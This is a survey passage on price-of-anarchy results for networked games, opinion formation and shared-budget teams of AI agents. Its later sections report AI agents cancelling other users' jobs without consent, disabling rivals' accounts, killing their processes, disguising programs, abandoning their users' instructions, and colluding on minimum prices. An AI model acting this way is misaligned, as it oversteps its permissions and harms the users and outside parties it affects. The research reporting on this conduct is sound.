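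*The Impact of Information in Greedy Submodular Maximization* (2018) narrowed the guarantee to between 1/(1 + α*) and 1/α*, where α* is a fractional version of α. It is the largest total weight the agents can have if the weights in any fully linked group add up to at most 1. If five agents form a ring and each has links only to its two neighbours, α is 2. Giving each agent a weight of 1/2 makes α* equal to 2.5, so the guarantee is between 29% and 40%.

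When agents can report to one place, a second round of selection is possible. In GreeDI, a 2016 method described in the survey *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026), several machines each select items from part of the data, and a final step selects from their merged results.

### Links that fail

Singh and Brown also provide a linear program that, like the ones for congestion games, calculates the exact guarantee for any graph and reward rule by finding the worst game. It groups agents into one kind if they have the same view and are seen by the same others. The program stays small when there are few kinds, but ten agents with ten different views produce about a million constraints.

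They used it to test what happens when links fail after the designer has fixed the reward rule. In the tests, j agents on the same resource produce j^d times its value, where d is between 0 (a covering game) and 1 (no overlap). Some agents could no longer observe any others. The rule that is best with full communication remained close to the best possible rule for the damaged network, so a designer may not need to know which links will fail. The marginal contribution rule did better than that rule at d = 0.25 and worse at d = 0.75. These results are numerical and cover only a few kinds of network.

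The guarantee depends as much on how far the agents' contributions overlap as on the graph. If fifteen agents cannot see one another's choices, in the worst case they all choose the same resource. At d = 0.75, they still produce 15^0.75, or 7.6, whereas they would produce 15 if they spread out. The guarantee is therefore 51%, compared with 7% in a covering game.

When agents help one another instead, the graph does not affect the best guarantee. Suppose that j agents on one task produce j² times its value, and that each of ten agents can work on a private task or a joint one, all worth 1. They produce 10 on their private tasks and would produce 100 together on the joint task. An agent that moves to the joint task alone earns no more than before, however many of the others it can see. Singh and Brown proved that the best guarantee in this case is 10% of the optimum for every graph, and that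 a rule that ignores the other agents achieves it.

### The smallest network that is enough

Collins, Hill and Brown (2026) ask which communication links a team needs in *Achieving Robust Performance using Minimal Communication in Resource Allocation Games*. In their model, each agent covers one resource and earns its marginal contribution. They assume that the agents can spread out without overlapping and that no agent has two options of equal value. With full communication, there is then always a strict equilibrium, where every agent would lose by switching and no two agents share a resource.

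Their method starts from such an equilibrium. Each agent needs to see only the agents covering resources that it could cover itself and that are worth more than its own. With these links, the chosen equilibrium is the only one. The agent with the most valuable resource takes it without seeing any other agent, the next agent sees whether its preferred resource is taken, and so on. If any link is missing, the chosen outcome is no longer an equilibrium.

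In the two-agent example without ties, the optimum has agent 2 on A and agent 1 on B. Agent 1 would prefer A, so it has to see agent 2, but agent 2 already has its best resource and doesn't need to see agent 1. If only agent 1 can see the other, the agents always reach the optimum. If both can see each other, the outcome worth 51% is also an equilibrium. If only agent 2 can see the other, that outcome is the only equilibrium.

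Collins and colleagues give a larger example with four agents and resources worth 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Each agent can cover any of the four, except that agent 4 can't cover the one worth 0.8. Five of the twelve possible one-way links are enough to guarantee the optimum, in which agents 1 to 4 cover the resources in order of value. If agent 2 can also see agent 3, these two may swap resources. Agent 4 sees agent 3 but not agent 2, so it assumes that the resource worth 0.7 is free and covers it a second time. The total falls from 3.0 to 2.4, or 80% of the optimum. Removing agent 2's view of agent 1 from the original five links instead also lowers the total to 2.4.

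With too few links, there may be no pure equilibrium. Suppose three agents each prefer a common resource to a private one, and agent 1 sees only agent 2, agent 2 only agent 3, and agent 3 only agent 1. Each wants the common resource exactly when the agent it sees is not using it. All three preferences can't be satisfied at once, so some agent always wants to switch. Guarantees based on pure equilibria, including those in the table, don't apply here.

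The method takes only milliseconds for 1,000 agents with eleven options each. However, the planner must know every agent's options and all the values, and with that information it could simply assign the resources itself. The method is more useful for deciding which links to protect or repair. The resulting network is also specific to one game, whereas Singh and Brown's bounds hold for every game on a given graph.

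### Drivers who learn about another road

Extra information can also harm those who receive it. Language-model agents sometimes do worse with messages than without, as the section on AI agents with a shared budget describes, and drivers can lose time by learning about a new road. *Informational Braess' Paradox* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2016) studies fluid traffic in which each group of users knows only some of the links and, at equilibrium, uses the fastest routes it knows.

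In one example, roads P and Q lead from the start to a junction, roads R and S lead from the junction to the destination, and road T goes straight there. A group with 3.25 units of traffic knows Q, R and T. A second group with 1 unit knows P, S and T. Then the first group also learns about P.

| Road | Delay with traffic x | Traffic before | Traffic after |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | x/2 | 1 | 1.5 |
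| Q | x + 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| R | 4x/3 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| S | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| T | x | 2.5 | 2.75 |

The change raises everybody's delay from 2.5 to 2.75. The first group switches from Q to P, which slows P down and drives the second group onto T. Road S, which doesn't slow down with traffic, is now empty, and the roads that do slow down carry more traffic.

The ordinary Braess's paradox cannot occur on this network, because no two routes use a road in opposite directions. The informational version is ruled out, whatever the latency functions and information, only if the network is a chain of one or more blocks and every route through a block has a link that no other route through it uses. Without T, the example would meet this condition, with P and Q as one block and R and S as the next. If all other users already know the whole network and the last group learns all of it too, the informational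 paradox is possible only on networks where the ordinary one is.

Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that few real road networks are safe. But their theorem shows only that harmful latency functions exist for the others, and they do not say how common such functions are.

Limited knowledge does not raise the worst-case ratio for total delay, which is still 4/3 for affine functions if the planner can also send users only along routes they know. The ratio for a single group can be higher. Suppose half of the traffic on Pigou's two links knows only the variable link. At equilibrium, everybody takes that link and the delay is 1. The planner would send the other half over the constant link, which would cut the uninformed half's delay to 1/2.

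## Forming opinions in a social network

When someone in a social network refuses to compromise on the opinion they state, their friends also face more disagreement, much as a driver who joins a busy road delays the others. In *How Bad Is Forming Your Own Opinion?*, Bindel, Kleinberg and Oren (2012) calculated how much this adds to the social cost.

### Two people who half agree

Each person i has a private belief s_i, a number such as a position on a political scale, which never changes. The opinion z_i that the person states may differ from it. The person's cost is

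(z_i − s_i)² + Σ w_ij (z_i − z_j)²

The first term is the discomfort of saying something one doesn't believe. The second is the disagreement with the people i listens to, where w_ij is the weight of the tie to person j. The opinion with the lowest cost is a weighted average of the person's own belief, with weight 1, and the opinions of those people.

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen proposed this averaging rule in 1990 to describe how groups influence their members. Bindel and colleagues treated it as a game in which each round of averaging is everyone's best response to the previous round. The game has only one Nash equilibrium, where the opinions settle, so the price of anarchy equals the price of stability.

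Suppose two people with beliefs 0 and 1 each give the other's opinion a weight of 1/2. Each repeatedly updates their opinion to an average in which their own belief counts for two thirds and the other's opinion for one third. Their opinions start at 0 and 1, move to 1/3 and 2/3, then to 2/9 and 7/9, and approach 1/4 and 3/4. At this limit, each person has a discomfort of (1/4)² = 1/16 and a disagreement of 1/2 × (1/2)² = 1/8, so the social cost is 2 × (1/16 + 1/8) = 0.375.

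If they stated 1/3 and 2/3 instead, the social cost would be 1/3, the lowest possible, so the ratio is 9/8. Both people stop too early because, from 1/4, moving slightly closer to the other person no longer benefits the one who moves but still reduces the other's disagreement.

### Why mutual influence costs at most an eighth

When influence is mutual, every disagreement appears twice in the social cost, once for each person, but each person considers only their own share. The equilibrium therefore minimises a version of the social cost that counts each disagreement once instead of twice. As with the potential in routing games, this implies that the price of anarchy is at most 2.

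The exact limit comes from splitting the beliefs into patterns that averaging can shrink but not reshape. For two people, the patterns are the part of their beliefs they share and the difference between them. In general, they are the eigenvectors of the network's Laplacian, a matrix that records the ties. Each pattern's eigenvalue, κ, measures how strongly the ties pull against it. For the difference between two people with a tie of weight w, κ is 2w.

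At the equilibrium, the pattern shrinks to 1/(1 + κ) of its size in the beliefs, and at the optimum to 1/(1 + 2κ). Dividing the two resulting costs gives

1 + κ / (2(1 + κ)²)

The fraction κ/(1 + κ)² is largest at κ = 1, where it equals 1/4, so the ratio is at most 1 + 1/8. The social cost is a sum over the patterns, so the same bound holds for any mixture of them. The loss is small for weak ties, because people hardly care about disagreement, and for strong ties, because they nearly agree anyway. For two people with a tie of weight 0.05 or 5, it is 4%.

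The limit holds for mutual networks of any size and shape. Bindel and colleagues show that it still holds if some people care more about their beliefs than others do, or if some participants, such as news sources, never change their position. *How Bad Is Forming Your Own Multidimensional Opinion?* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2025) extends it to opinions on several linked topics.

The number 9/8 depends on squaring the gaps between opinions. In *Coevolutionary Opinion Formation Games*, Bhawalkar, Gollapudi and Munagala (2013) calculated that the worst-case ratio is about 1.19 for the power 1.5 and 1.09 for the power 3, and that it approaches 2 as the power falls towards 1. Banihashem and colleagues proved that steeper costs cannot remove the loss altogether. For any smooth, convex cost function, some network has a ratio of at least about 1.06, or comes arbitrarily close to it.

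### Leaders who listen to nobody

The ratio has no upper limit if influence can run one way. Suppose 100 followers with belief 0 all listen, with weight 1, to a leader with belief 1 who listens to nobody. The leader states 1 and has no cost. Each follower states 1/2, with a discomfort of 1/4 and a disagreement of 1/4, so the social cost is 50. If the leader stated 0, all the followers could state their beliefs, and the only cost would be the leader's discomfort of 1. The minimum social cost is slightly lower, at 0.98, so the ratio is 51, and it grows linearly with the number of followers.

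The equilibrium can be much worse than the optimum even if nobody has a huge audience. Suppose each person has only eight followers, who have eight followers each, and so on, and that the person at the top has belief 1 while everyone else has belief 0. The influence of the person at the top halves with each level down, so each person's cost is a quarter of the cost one level up. Each level has eight times as many people, so its total cost doubles. With four levels of followers, the social cost is 60 at equilibrium and at most 1 at the optimum.

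A new tie can lower the social cost at equilibrium, but it can never lower the minimum cost a planner could achieve, because it only adds another possible disagreement. This is the reverse of Braess's network, where a new link can harm selfish users but never a planner. If the leader starts to listen to one of the 100 followers, the leader's opinion moves to 2/3 and every follower's to 1/3, and the social cost falls from 50 to about 22. If the leader listens to all 100, the cost falls to 0.99.

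In any network whose ties all have the same weight, making every one-way tie mutual brings the social cost at equilibrium to at most 9/4 times the original optimum. The new equilibrium's cost is at most 9/8 times the new optimum, which is at most twice the old one because no disagreement counts more than twice as much as before. Bindel and colleagues prove that choosing the best ties to add is NP-hard when their number is fixed.

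### Balanced influence

Between these extremes are networks in which everybody has as many listeners as people they listen to. If all ties have weight 1 and nobody listens to more than Δ others, the ratio is at most Δ + 1.

The ratio can get arbitrarily close to this limit of 2 in a large ring where each person listens only to the next one. If beliefs change gradually around the ring, each person ends up stating roughly the next person's belief. Since everyone's stated opinion shifts by about the same amount, neighbours disagree as much as if they had all stated their own beliefs, but they also feel the discomfort of not doing so. With the worst beliefs, the ratio is 1.57 for ten people and 1.99 for a hundred. Bindel and colleagues did not know of any balanced network with a ratio above 2. *Bounds on the Price of Anarchy* (2016) covers a wider class of networks, in which nobody influences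 others more than others influence them.

### When there is no middle position

Some opinions allow no compromise, such as a vote for one of two parties. Suppose two friends both prefer party A, and each has a cost of 1 for backing B and a cost of 2 for disagreeing with the other. If both back B, each has a cost of 1, and switching alone would raise it to 2, so this is an equilibrium. Neither would have any cost if both backed A, so the price of anarchy is unbounded.

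With a continuous scale and squared gaps, the friends would move towards A, since a tiny step causes almost no disagreement. If costs are proportional to the gaps themselves, they stay where they are even on a continuous scale. People then state a median instead of an average, and Bhawalkar and colleagues show that the ratio is again unbounded.

The best equilibrium is much better than the worst. *Decentralized Dynamics for Finite Opinion Games* (2013) shows that the price of stability with two options is 2, and a star network comes close to this value. Suppose 99 outer people prefer B, the person at the centre prefers A, and each disagreement costs both sides 1/100. Backing A costs the centre 0.99 and backing B would cost it 1, so it stays with A. The social cost is 1.98, compared with 1 if everyone backed B.

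Chierichetti, Kleinberg and Oren (2013), in *On Discrete Preferences and Coordination*, found that at least one equilibrium is optimal if each tie weighs at least as much as a person's own preference and the options lie on a line, such as left, centre and right.

### Choosing whom to listen to

If followers could choose whom to listen to, they would not listen to a leader so far from their own beliefs. In Bhawalkar and colleagues' second model, each person listens to the K people whose stated opinions are closest to their own private belief. Let ρ be the weight of a person's belief relative to those K people combined. If ρ is above 1, the price of anarchy is at most a constant, even though one person can still influence another without being influenced in return. If ρ is small, the worst case is at least 1/ρ², or 100 for ρ = 0.1, so people who are very open to others risk the largest losses.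 A pure equilibrium may not exist, because a person who changes their opinion can gain or lose listeners. In *Bounding the inefficiency of compromise in opinion formation*, Caragiannis, Kanellopoulos and Voudouris (2017) also found that the loss in a related model depends strongly on the number of people each person listens to.

Jiang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-based Modeling*, simulated this kind of network with beliefs taken from 5,199 Reddit comments on gun control and abortion. They gave 50 agents positions between −1 and 1 and let each listen to the five others whose beliefs were closest to its own. Some agents followed the averaging rule, and the rest were copies of Phi-4, a small language model from 2024, which read their neighbours' arguments and wrote a reply. A separate program turned each reply into a number. The planner could change the opinions but not the ties.

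| Measure | All agents average | All agents are language models |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio to the optimum | 1.14 | 5.56 |
| Part due to disagreement | 0.96 | 3.14 |
| Part due to discomfort | 0.18 | 2.42 |
| Variance of stated opinions | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The averaging agents' ratio was slightly above 9/8, which is possible because about 15% of their ties ran one way. The language models were less polarised but had a far higher social cost, about half of which came from moving away from their original positions. Replacing six of the 50 averaging agents with language models raised the ratio to 2.99.

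The figure of 5.56 is not a price of anarchy in the usual sense, because the language-model agents weren't trying to minimise the cost used to evaluate them. Some of it may also be measurement error, because each agent's prompt described its position in words, using one of five broad categories, while the cost was calculated from an exact number. The experiment used only one model and had no human participants for comparison.

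The averaging rule itself has better support. According to *Countering Election Sway* (2025), Friedkin and Francesco Bullo pointed out that it is the only such model tested in a consistent series of experiments with people. Those experiments can show how opinions move, but not how much discomfort people feel, which also affects the ratio.

### Agreement and truth

The social cost in these games counts only discomfort and disagreement. If everybody believes and states the same falsehood, it is zero.

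In the example of the leader with 100 followers, the plan with the lowest social cost can produce less accurate opinions than the equilibrium. If the leader is right, the equilibrium brings every follower halfway to the truth. Under the plan with the lowest social cost, the leader states 0.02 and the followers 0.01, so they all end up far from the truth. If the followers are right, this plan gives both a lower social cost and more accurate opinions than the equilibrium.

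A planner's optimum never changes the group's average opinion, because each tie pulls two people towards each other by equal amounts. The equilibrium also preserves the average when influence is balanced and everybody gives their own belief the same weight. In mutual networks of this kind, the loss of up to an eighth therefore does not affect the accuracy of the average opinion. With one-way influence, the average can move a long way, as in the leader's network, where it goes from 0.01 to 0.50.

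Razaq and Altafini (2025), in *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions*, study accuracy directly. In the basic case, people's beliefs are independent estimates that are right on average, and some are more precise than others. Averaging under the Friedkin–Johnsen rule introduces no systematic error, but it can make the group's average more or less precise, depending on whose beliefs count most. The average is most precise when each person's influence is inversely proportional to the variance of their estimate.

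In the leader's network, the leader's belief makes up half of the final average. If all 101 people are equally well informed, the variance of the average is 26 times what it would be if nobody had listened to anyone else. Listening to the leader improves the average only if the leader's typical error is less than about 17% of a follower's.

In a related model, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2020), in *The ambiguous role of social influence on the wisdom of crowds*, found that social influence improves the crowd's average opinion if that average starts far from the truth, but makes it worse in most other cases.

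A few people can have a large effect on how accurate a network's opinions are. Ristache, Spaeh and Tsourakakis (2024), in *Wiser than the Wisest of Crowds*, took a Twitter network that discussed the war in Ukraine and changed how stubborn 50 of its members were. Depending on which members they chose, the mean squared error of the stated opinions rose by up to 208% or fell by up to 51%. They used the average private belief as a stand-in for the truth, so their results don't show whether the crowd was wrong on average.

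Selfishness also affects how much people learn before they talk. In *Endogenous Network Structures with Precision and Dimension Choices* (2025), everybody wants the group's final consensus to be accurate, but each person bears the cost of their own research. Influential people do more research, though less than in proportion to their influence. The gap between people's choices and a planner's depends only on the size of the group. For example, if the cost of research rises with the square of its precision, people in a group of a thousand choose a tenth of the precision that a planner would. They do too little research because others benefit without sharing the cost, as happens when someone stores a file that others can fetch for free.

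## AI agents that serve different users from one budget

AI agents that serve different users from one resource also need somebody to decide whose work to drop, a task that benefits the whole group. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, found that agents often fail to make this decision, and that users can end up much worse off when each has their own agent than when one agent serves them all.

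The study uses 77 scenarios in which several users with different goals share one resource, and 74 of them form a benchmark called MAMUBench. In each scenario, it compares a coordinator, a single agent that serves every user, with teams in which each user has a separate agent. Agents can message one another in a talking team but not in a silent team. The table gives average results for two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

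| What the users share | What the score measures | Opus 5, talking team | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, talking team | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A token budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the optimum | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Test machines before a software release | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best plan | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| A clinic's calendar | Urgent patients with a timely appointment, with any displaced patient rebooked | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |
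| A group order or booking | Runs that honour one user's special request | 44% | 88% | 37% | 75% |

### Ninety-two jobs and a third of the tokens

In the first environment, between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight budget of tokens, the chunks of text that language models process. In one scenario, four researchers have 92 jobs that start automatically in the evening. The jobs need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. Nadia needs 72 million for evidence that executives will use in a launch decision, Viktor 54 million for a paper, Omar 72 million for routine checks, and Rosa 90 million for an experiment that can wait until Friday. Running all of Nadia's jobs and half of Viktor's, for example, would use 99 million. Any agent can pause or cancel any job, including other users' jobs.

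If nobody intervenes, the jobs together use about 320,000 tokens a minute, and the budget runs out after a little over five hours. Nadia's, Viktor's and Omar's jobs each need 15 hours, so all three stop about a third of the way through without producing a result.

Paliskara and colleagues valued each job by how important its user had said it was. They divided the value of the finished jobs by the highest value possible within the budget, which they calculated exactly. Silent teams reached 7% of this optimum with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. Teams that exchanged messages did better, but still reached less than half of what the coordinator did.

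As teams of Sonnet 5 agents grew from four to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, it fell from 82% to 25%. Larger teams also scored lower, and in a regression, the lower scores were most strongly associated with tokens spent on jobs that never finished.

Some models cancelled or paused other users' jobs without consent. OpenAI's models and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max did so between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times, and Opus 5 never did. Runs in which this happened usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, which is unsurprising when the budget covers only a third of the work. A language model judged whether users had consented, and nobody checked its judgements against human ones.

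Adding a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, raised the score by 13 to 57 percentage points, depending on the team's size and the lead's powers and instructions. When the lead was told to rank jobs strictly by value per token, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator. This comparison slightly favours the teams, because every lead was told to put the budget where it did the most good per token, while the coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone.

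### Release queues and urgent patients

In the second environment, four users each want a faulty code change repaired and merged before a release deadline. Each change must pass tests on one or two shared machines, and there isn't time for all four. In the hardest scenario, the tests need 130 minutes and the deadline is 105 minutes away, so the best plan drops the least important change.

Teams merged the more valuable change first in only 19% to 49% of pairs of merged changes, which is worse than chance, while the coordinator did so in at least 97%. In the hardest scenario, teams of Opus 5 agents that talked to each other scored 65% as high as the best plan, and adding a lead without guidance lowered this to 38%. When Paliskara and colleagues told the agents the release manager's order of priority, the score rose to 97%. Sonnet 5 teams also needed an instruction that the owner of the last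 change should stand down. The evidence for these fixes comes from at most five runs per scenario.

The clinic environment mainly tests whether facts reach the right agent. All appointments are taken, so fitting in an urgent patient means moving a routine one. In some scenarios, the facts that make a patient urgent are scattered over several calls. For example, a man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, rings one agent to postpone a routine blood test. Later, his daughter rings another agent about her inhaler and mentions that a dentist has given her father an antibiotic. According to his chart, he needs a test on the day he starts any medicine that interacts with warfarin, but neither call alone shows that he needs one.

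When a single call contained all the facts, GPT-5.6-sol teams handled 93% of urgent patients properly and the coordinator handled 97%. When the facts were scattered, the teams handled 57% properly and the coordinator 93%.

Only one of the five models, GPT-5.6-terra, did clearly better when its agents could message each other. Opus 5 teams succeeded with 81% of patients without messages and 70% with them, and Qwen3.8-max teams with 81% and 77%. Agents without messages still shared the calendar and the patients' notes, so they could pass on facts that way. Paliskara and colleagues don't establish why messages hurt, but missing facts weren't the main problem for Opus 5. For 80% of the patients it missed in the scattered scenarios, some agent had all the facts by the end, but no agent booked a timely appointment. Opus 5 agents most often offered a later day instead of moving a routine patient.

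Three instructions solved most of this: don't offer an urgent patient an alternative to a same-day visit, act on what other callers say about a patient, and book before ending the call. With them, success rose from 71% to 95% for Opus 5 teams and from 65% to 92% for Sonnet 5 teams. Both rates were well above those of the coordinators, which did not receive these instructions.

### Orders placed before anyone reads the messages

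In the last environment, each user's agent adds to a shared food order or booking, and one user has a special request. In one scenario, four colleagues have $92 for dinner. One of them has coeliac disease and left a note asking the team not to spend the budget on the expensive gluten-free dishes, because two plain side dishes are enough for him. An order that follows the note costs $91.90, which leaves 10 cents.

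Across four models, the agent that placed the order had been sent the request in at least 94% of completed runs, but had it in view at checkout in only 47% to 67%. Agents received messages only between turns, so one could check out while a message was still waiting. Agents that had the request in view were far more likely to honour it. They also edited other users' items in ways that broke the request in about two thirds to three quarters of runs.

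Letting only a lead check out didn't help when Paliskara and colleagues reran failed runs with Opus 5. The success rate was 47%, compared with 46% when nothing had changed. When the ordering system blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded. Written house rules, such as not touching other people's items without asking, raised the success rate in new runs from 44% to 58%, still far below the coordinator's 88%.

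### Why these scores are not prices of anarchy

A price of anarchy describes the worst equilibrium, and nobody has shown that these teams reached an equilibrium, so their score of 30% of the optimum may not be comparable to the shares of the optimum in earlier sections. In the scenario with 92 jobs, inaction is not an equilibrium, because an idle agent could easily do better for its own user. Omar's agent, for example, could pause most of his jobs and raise one of them from one worker to 40. Under the system's posted rules, that job would finish in about 23 minutes. The agent could complete more than ten jobs this way before the budget ran out, without touching anybody else's.

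Equilibria worse than these results may also exist. In a simplified version of the game, each agent cares only about its own user, all agents act once at the same moment, and cancelled jobs stay cancelled. If every agent cancels all the other users' jobs, nothing runs, and no agent can change that by holding back. The share of the optimum is then 0, as it is when selfish radio stations all transmit in every slot. The measured 30% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the value of the worst equilibrium.

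The scores are also averages over chosen scenarios, while a price of anarchy is a worst case. The clinic scenarios may favour the coordinator, because Paliskara and colleagues selected ones in which a Sonnet 5 coordinator could succeed with 80% of patients.

Agents in the token and release environments didn't know the values behind their scores and had to infer them from remarks, such as Rosa saying that Friday would be fine. The exact percentages therefore depend on numbers that the agents never saw. Whether the team or the coordinator did better depends less on those numbers, since replacing them with ranks in the same order changed which did better in only one of 128 comparisons.

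On the token budget, the team scored 47% as much as the coordinator with Opus 5 and 38% as much with Sonnet 5. This ratio measures a coordination gap, the value lost by giving each user a separate agent, but the coordinator isn't optimal. It lost 36% of the attainable value with Opus 5 and 68% with Sonnet 5, and the clinic teams with the three instructions scored 13% more than the Opus 5 coordinator, which would be impossible if the coordinator were optimal.

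### Four sources of loss

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies people who delegate decisions to agents. It distinguishes between agents failing to do what their users want and agents failing to work well together, and divides each failure into mismatched preferences and a lack of ability.

In one example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway worth 6 and a beach road worth 2. If they choose the same road, each loses 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. Both take the motorway and get 3 each, because a car that switched to the beach road would get only 2. Using both roads would give a total of 8 instead of 6, so the only equilibrium reaches 75% of the optimum. If both cars are perfectly competent and act on their passengers' preferences, the whole loss comes from the passengers' conflicting aims.

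Sourbut and colleagues measure an agent's individual ability by where its payoff lies between the worst and the best it could have obtained, given what the others did. A car that takes the beach road by mistake while the other is on the motorway scores 0 on this scale, yet the total rises to 8. Less able agents can therefore reduce the loss from conflicting aims, much as careless learners did in Braess's network. So the sources of loss don't simply add up.

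Losses among agents on a shared budget can come from conflicting aims, failed coordination, missing information or limited ability, and the *Worse Together* experiments allow a rough diagnosis. In the clinic, the gap between GPT-5.6-sol teams and the coordinator grew from 4 to 36 points when the facts were scattered, which suggests that agents lacked information and had difficulty piecing it together. Unread messages, a coordination failure, caused much of the trouble with group orders. Conflicting aims can't explain much of the loss in the clinic or the release queue, since instructions and a list of priorities recovered most of it while each agent still served its own user. The cause is less clear in the token budget, because a lead both settles disputes and organises the work.

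The coordinator fell short partly because of its limited ability and partly because it didn't know the values either. Ability also matters when agents share a goal. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* describes an experiment with 260 configurations that held tasks, tools and computing budgets constant. The most reliable predictor of whether coordination helped or hurt was how well a single agent did alone.

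### Agents with incompatible goals

The aims conflict far more sharply in an experiment from August 2026, described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Three copies of the same model each had to rewrite one program in a different programming language, and at first none of them knew about the others. Over four hours, the agents disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that kept killing rival processes, and disguised their own programs as someone else's.

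The outcome depended on the model. In 98% of the 120 runs with Claude Mythos 5, the agents eventually agreed on a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking the others out, or never settled. The strongest models often locked out their rivals before making peace, so greater ability didn't simply make agents more peaceful. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language ran fastest, and the losers gave up their users' instructions.

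These results can't be used to calculate what share of the optimum the agents achieved. Only one language can win, so the best outcome depends on how much each user cares, and Anthropic put no values on the outcomes. A truce that stops all three migrations until a human decides might be the best result for the users, or it might waste four hours.

Other experiments in the same report show large losses without any conflict. Groups of four agents had to choose the better of two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts each known to only one agent favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of cases, and groups of the other models did so in 17% to 36%.

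In a different test, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with up to 30 requests a second, the way selfish senders overload a free link. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

### Auctions among AI agents

A true price of anarchy is available for some markets of AI agents. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, October 2026) studies a market in which agents bid for the right to answer a user's prompt. The highest bidder pays its bid, answers the prompt and earns a reward that depends on the quality of the answer. An agent values a prompt at the reward it expects minus its costs.

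Bidders gain by bidding less than their value, so a prompt can go to an agent that doesn't have the highest value. If an agent with a value of 1 bids 0.70 and an agent with a value of 0.80 bids 0.75, the second agent wins and the market loses 0.20 in value. Each agent knows its own value and the probability distribution of the others' values, and at equilibrium no agent can raise its expected profit by bidding differently.

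However the agents' values are related, every equilibrium reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the optimum. This follows from a version of the smoothness argument. Let the agent with the highest value, v, consider a random bid b between 0 and (1 − 1/e)v, with probability density 1/(v − b). If the highest rival bid is p, its expected profit is at least

∫ (v − b) · 1/(v − b) db = (1 − 1/e)v − p

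where the integral runs from p to (1 − 1/e)v. The agent needn't know that its value is the highest, because none of these bids can lose money. At equilibrium its average profit is at least this high, and the platform receives at least p, since the winning bid is no lower than any rival's. Profit and revenue together make up the total value, so on average the total is at least (1 − 1/e)v.

If the agents' values are independent of one another, the guarantee rises to 1 − 1/e², or about 86%. Trivedi and colleagues also consider the case where at least two agents always value the prompt at a share α or more of the average highest value. This condition may suit AI markets better, because many models perform similarly. Competition then keeps the winning bid above that level, and the guarantee is α plus 63% of the remaining 1 − α, or 82% when α is one half.

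They also simulated a market of 110 language models, using recorded scores for more than 30,000 prompts. The equilibrium they calculated reached 99.2% of the optimum. When they looked for a wasteful equilibrium, by letting each agent choose the most harmful bid that kept its profit within 5% of the best possible, the result was still 98.8%. Small markets with little competition lost more. A market with one strong general model and three weak or specialised ones lost 5.1%, while a similar market with two general models lost 0.8%.

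A program calculated all these bids, so the simulation shows how good the equilibrium is but not whether language models would reach it. The theory also assumes that rewards honestly reflect the quality of the answers. *Worse Together* does have agents, but it has no equilibrium.

### What a proper test would need

A test should start with a game whose equilibria and optimum are known. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, come close. They had copies of Gemini Pro bid for shares of a link under Kelly's rule, which divides capacity in proportion to payments. If two agents each value the whole link at 2, each bids 0.5 at equilibrium and makes a profit of 0.5. Agents told to maximise their profit in the current round settled at the equilibrium. Agents given a ten-round horizon and a hint that lower bids would benefit everybody moved towards much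 lower bids. If both bid 0.1, each makes a profit of 0.9.

Yao and colleagues describe this as approaching the social optimum, but their total leaves out the operator who receives the payments. The link is worth 2 however the agents divide it, so the equilibrium wastes nothing, and the low bids only shift 0.8 from the operator to the agents. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents running competing shops agreed on minimum prices by the third round, which also helps the players at the expense of people outside the game. The experimenter therefore has to decide in advance whose costs to include in the total.

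Each agent needs a stated payoff, and the group's score has to be the sum of these payoffs. To check for an equilibrium, the experimenter can rerun an episode with one agent replaced by a program that plays the best response to the others. If the replacement earns much more, the original outcome was not an equilibrium. The size of the gain also measures the agent's ability, as in the work of Sourbut and colleagues. If the game has a smoothness bound, low regret would be enough to apply it to agents that play many rounds.

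Controls can help to separate the four sources of loss:

| Change to the experiment | Source of loss it targets |
|---|---|
| Reward every agent for the group's total value | Conflicting aims |
| Give the agents an agreed plan at the start | Failed coordination |
| Show every agent all the requests and the scoring values | Missing information |
| Give one coordinator the same facts, tools and instructions, and compare it with the optimum | Limited ability |

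Because the sources interact, the experimenter would have to test these changes both separately and together. The experimenter would also have to vary the wording of the prompts, since the format of the history alone changed how language models played Braess's network.

Calculating a price of anarchy also means searching for the worst equilibrium across a class of games, which takes a lot of compute when the scenarios are large. One pass through MAMUBench with teams of communicating Opus 5 agents processes about 3.4 billion tokens, so a first test would probably have to use games in which a few agents each have a few choices.
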